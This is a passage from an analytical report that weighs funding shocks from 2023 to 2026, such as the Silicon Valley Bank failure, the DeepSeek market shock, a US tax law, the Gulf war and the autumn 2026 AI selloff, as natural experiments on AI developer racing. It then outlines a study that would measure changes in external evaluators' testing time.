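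*The Impact of Silicon Valley Bank Bankruptcy on Startup Funding* compares 23,061 American funding rounds before and after the bank's failure. Funding rose by 9 per cent for early-stage companies and fell by 9 per cent for later-stage ones. Even if the leading developers' funding had fallen by the full 9 per cent, the loss would have been tiny compared with Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment.

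The downturn could also have affected racing because start-ups that ran out of money laid off engineers whom AI developers could hire. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude four days after the bank failed, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August. The release dates therefore don't show how either company responded.

### The DeepSeek share-price shock, January 2025

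On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this the largest one-day loss in stock-market history. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train a strong model so cheaply, developers would buy fewer chips.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this episode with the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The table gives some of the price changes it reports.

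| | 24 to 27 January 2025 | 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Philadelphia index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The January shock hit the companies that sell chips much harder than those that train models, and it doesn't seem to have reduced developers' spending. Within two weeks, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta forecast more than $320 billion of combined capital spending for 2025, up from $246 billion in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion that March.

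Even if funding had fallen, the event would fail as a test of money's effect, because a rival's new model caused it. The day after the crash, Altman promised to "pull up some releases", according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). His response reflects the alarm in the lottery example. DeepSeek also published methods that let other developers do more with the same chips.

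The fall in the shares of two developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, after Kimi K3 appeared does not clearly isolate the effect of money. A rival's model was again the likely cause, and the same window included company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga presents his figures as descriptive, not causal. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and some commentators speculated that American developers keep finished models in reserve to answer competitors. Taboga found no public evidence for this. If it is true, developers could respond to a rival's release within days, long before any change in funding had an effect.

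### The American tax law of July 2025

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, such as servers, from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on servers that it would otherwise deduct evenly over five years. At the 21 per cent tax rate, its tax bill falls by $21 billion in the first year instead of by $4.2 billion in each of the five years. The total saving is the same, as Amazon pointed out in a statement quoted by To Vima, but the company has $16.8 billion more cash in the first year. If it can earn 5 per cent on the money, getting it early is worth about $1.9 billion, or about 2 per cent of the price of the servers. The actual gain was smaller, because the earlier rules already let companies deduct part of the cost at once.

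Gardner (2026) calculated in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla received $51 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, much of it probably because of the law. His employer, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), attributed $5 billion of Meta's saving, equal to about 7 per cent of its capital spending that year, to faster deductions.

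One advantage of the law as a test is that it helped some developers much more than others. Google and Meta had large taxable profits to reduce. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money, so they got little immediate benefit, although the companies that rent them chips may have passed on some of their savings. The gain also varied among profitable companies. A minimum tax from 2022 reduced Meta's gain by $16 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* (2025).

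It has several weaknesses too:

- **Lobbying.** The companies helped to bring the law about. Business groups had pressed for the deductions for years, according to Quartz, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Alphabet's chief executive to object to the company's lobbying.
- **Another route.** The law made equipment cheaper, which encourages a company to buy more chips however much cash it has.
- **Little need for the money.** The six companies with the largest tax breaks, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, held nearly half a trillion dollars in cash between them, according to Groz (2026).
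- **Timing.** Meta had begun rebuilding its AI team before the law passed, after its Llama 4 models disappointed.

Spending kept rising after the law passed. *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Alphabet planned to double its capital spending to nearly $185 billion in 2026 and Amazon planned to spend $200 billion. But the boom had started earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that American investment in information technology grew at annualised rates of 36, 20 and 5 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025, so growth was slowest in the quarter when the law took effect. Some companies may have bought equipment early because they expected the law to cover it.

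### The Gulf investment slump that did not happen

A war that stopped Gulf governments from investing would be a good test of money's effect, because it would cut off funding for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran attacked its Arab neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, and much of the region's oil income stopped. Twelve days into the war, Reuters' *UAE says no change to investment plans as Gulf states review* cited an official who said that three of the four largest Gulf economies were reviewing their investments and might reverse some pledges.

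The expected fall in Gulf investment did not happen. The five highest-spending Gulf sovereign funds invested almost $26 billion between March and May, a faster pace than over the previous five years (Semafor, *Gulf bosses optimistic over post-war rebound*). Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of the year, nearly half of it in the United States (Belbagi, 2026, *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?*). In October they were still on course for one of their busiest years (Martin, 2026, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*). Several reports on the war's effects rely on one consultancy, Global SWF, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

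The Qatar Investment Authority, which had backed Anthropic and xAI, was the exception. It invested about $2 billion a quarter less than before, according to The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026). Even if all of that money had been meant for Anthropic, it would equal less than 2 per cent of the $111 billion by which Anthropic's cash and short-term investments grew in the first half of 2026. The war also set off a global energy crisis, which could have raised the cost of running data centres. Even if Gulf investment had slumped, a study would therefore have had to separate the effect of less money from any effect of higher energy costs.

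### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq index set a record on 6 October 2026. On 5 November it fell 5.5 per cent, its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in market value (IBTimes UK, *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session*, 2026). The data-centre company CoreWeave fell 12 per cent and the cost of insuring its debt reached a record, while Amazon and Alphabet fell by 2.5 per cent or less (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). By 16 November the Nasdaq was more than 10 per cent below its peak (Financial Express, *Wall Street reels from AI selloff as Nvidia earnings, Anthropic IPO loom*, 2026).

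Some of the causes lay outside AI. American interest rates had risen in late summer, and the Democrats had just won the midterm elections. But investors cared about the election largely because they expected new restrictions on data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. Such pauses would slow developers even if they had unlimited money. Investors also worried that AI spending would not pay off, and this loss of optimism is the confounder itself. Later in the month, Nvidia's chief executive resigned and the US government tightened its rules on China's access to AI chips.

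This is still the only one of the five episodes in which a leading developer had trouble raising money. Exame (2026) reports that on 1 December OpenAI was still struggling to complete a round of up to $20 billion, and that it had given investors more time to join and postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027. OpenAI was also planning to borrow, but the main rating agencies had not yet rated its debt, which could make the loans more expensive. Anthropic had no such trouble, so falling markets cannot fully explain OpenAI's difficulty.

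The two companies' actions since the crash show little so far. Anthropic released two models four days after the crash, and OpenAI had a successor to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by November, but both companies must have trained these models earlier. Anthropic had announced before the crash that it was delaying its next training run.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have estimated how funding affects racing between AI developers, although an economics working paper may have been overlooked. The closest studies cover parts of the question. Taboga measures share prices but makes no claim about causes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* randomly assigns people to different levels of risk but gives nobody extra money.

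*Real Option AI* (2025) offers a testable theory in which a developer chooses between a cheap, easily reversible update and a costly, irreversible new model. The theory predicts that debt has little effect on when developers release reversible updates but a stronger effect on when they release major models, and that developers publish less about their performance just before a major release. The paper does not test either prediction.

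### A study that someone could start now

The autumn 2026 fall is the best opportunity, partly because its effects have not yet appeared. A researcher could publish the whole plan before seeing any results, which would rule out choosing the comparison that gives the most striking answer.

The claims also predict different results when a developer loses funding. If money intensifies racing (claim (a)), the developer should race less, and its testing should get longer, or at least no shorter. If money lets developers slow down (claim (c)), the developer should rush out its next model and test it less. If beliefs drive racing (claim (b)), its testing should stay about the same.

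1. **Outcome.** The main measure is the number of days that outside evaluators have with a near-final model. Developers rarely publish this, but METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research know when they received each model and could release the dates without their findings. Release dates are a second measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) has already calculated how often eight developers advance on a set of benchmarks, leaving out tests on which repeated entries or near-perfect scores would distort the result. Changes to safety policies are a third. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of these policies, and found one that went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.
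2. **Comparison group.** The researcher sorts the same eight developers by how much they needed new outside money on 30 September 2026. OpenAI and probably Mistral needed it most. Google, Meta and Alibaba had profits from other businesses, and Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI's owner SpaceX had recently raised large sums.
3. **Time lag.** The study compares the year before 5 November 2026 with the year beginning in February 2027. The gap leaves out models that were nearly finished when share prices fell. Effects on the largest training runs need at least another year.
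4. **Placebo test.** The researcher repeats the calculation as if the crash had come on 5 November 2025, using only data from before the real one. If the two groups were already drifting apart, a gap after the real crash would mean little.

The autumn fall is not a clean natural experiment, because OpenAI also promised stronger safeguards after its safety incidents in the summer and September. Longer testing in 2027 might therefore have nothing to do with investors. Shorter testing would be better evidence of their influence, because it would go against those promises.

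The greatest limitation is the small number of developers. Eight developers form 28 possible pairs, so if the crash had no effect, OpenAI and Mistral would have a 1 in 28 chance, or 3.6 per cent, of being the two whose testing shortened most. That is just below the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and any less extreme result would be above it. If OpenAI were the only developer to lose funding, the chance would be 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent, so no result could be significant.

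The smallest effect the study could reliably detect depends on how much testing time changes for other reasons. If the change from one year to the next typically varies between developers by 30 per cent, a study with two developers in one group and six in the other would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 82 per cent or larger. It would probably detect a cut from four weeks to five days, but not one from four weeks to two weeks. The 30 per cent figure may be too low, because METR had a "relatively short time" with OpenAI's o3 and about four weeks with GPT-5 only four months later.

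A study could not realistically detect the effect of a smaller change in funding. If Meta had spent its whole $5 billion tax saving on chips, and everything it did had sped up in proportion, the effect would have been 7 per cent. A study would need about 290 developers in each group to detect an effect of that size.

Better measurement would help more than waiting for new developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. These evaluators could record how long the company planned to test each model, how long it did test it, and who asked for any change. If the records reduced the unexplained variation from 30 to 10 per cent, a study of the same eight developers could detect an effect of about 27 per cent, such as a cut in testing time from four weeks to just under three.
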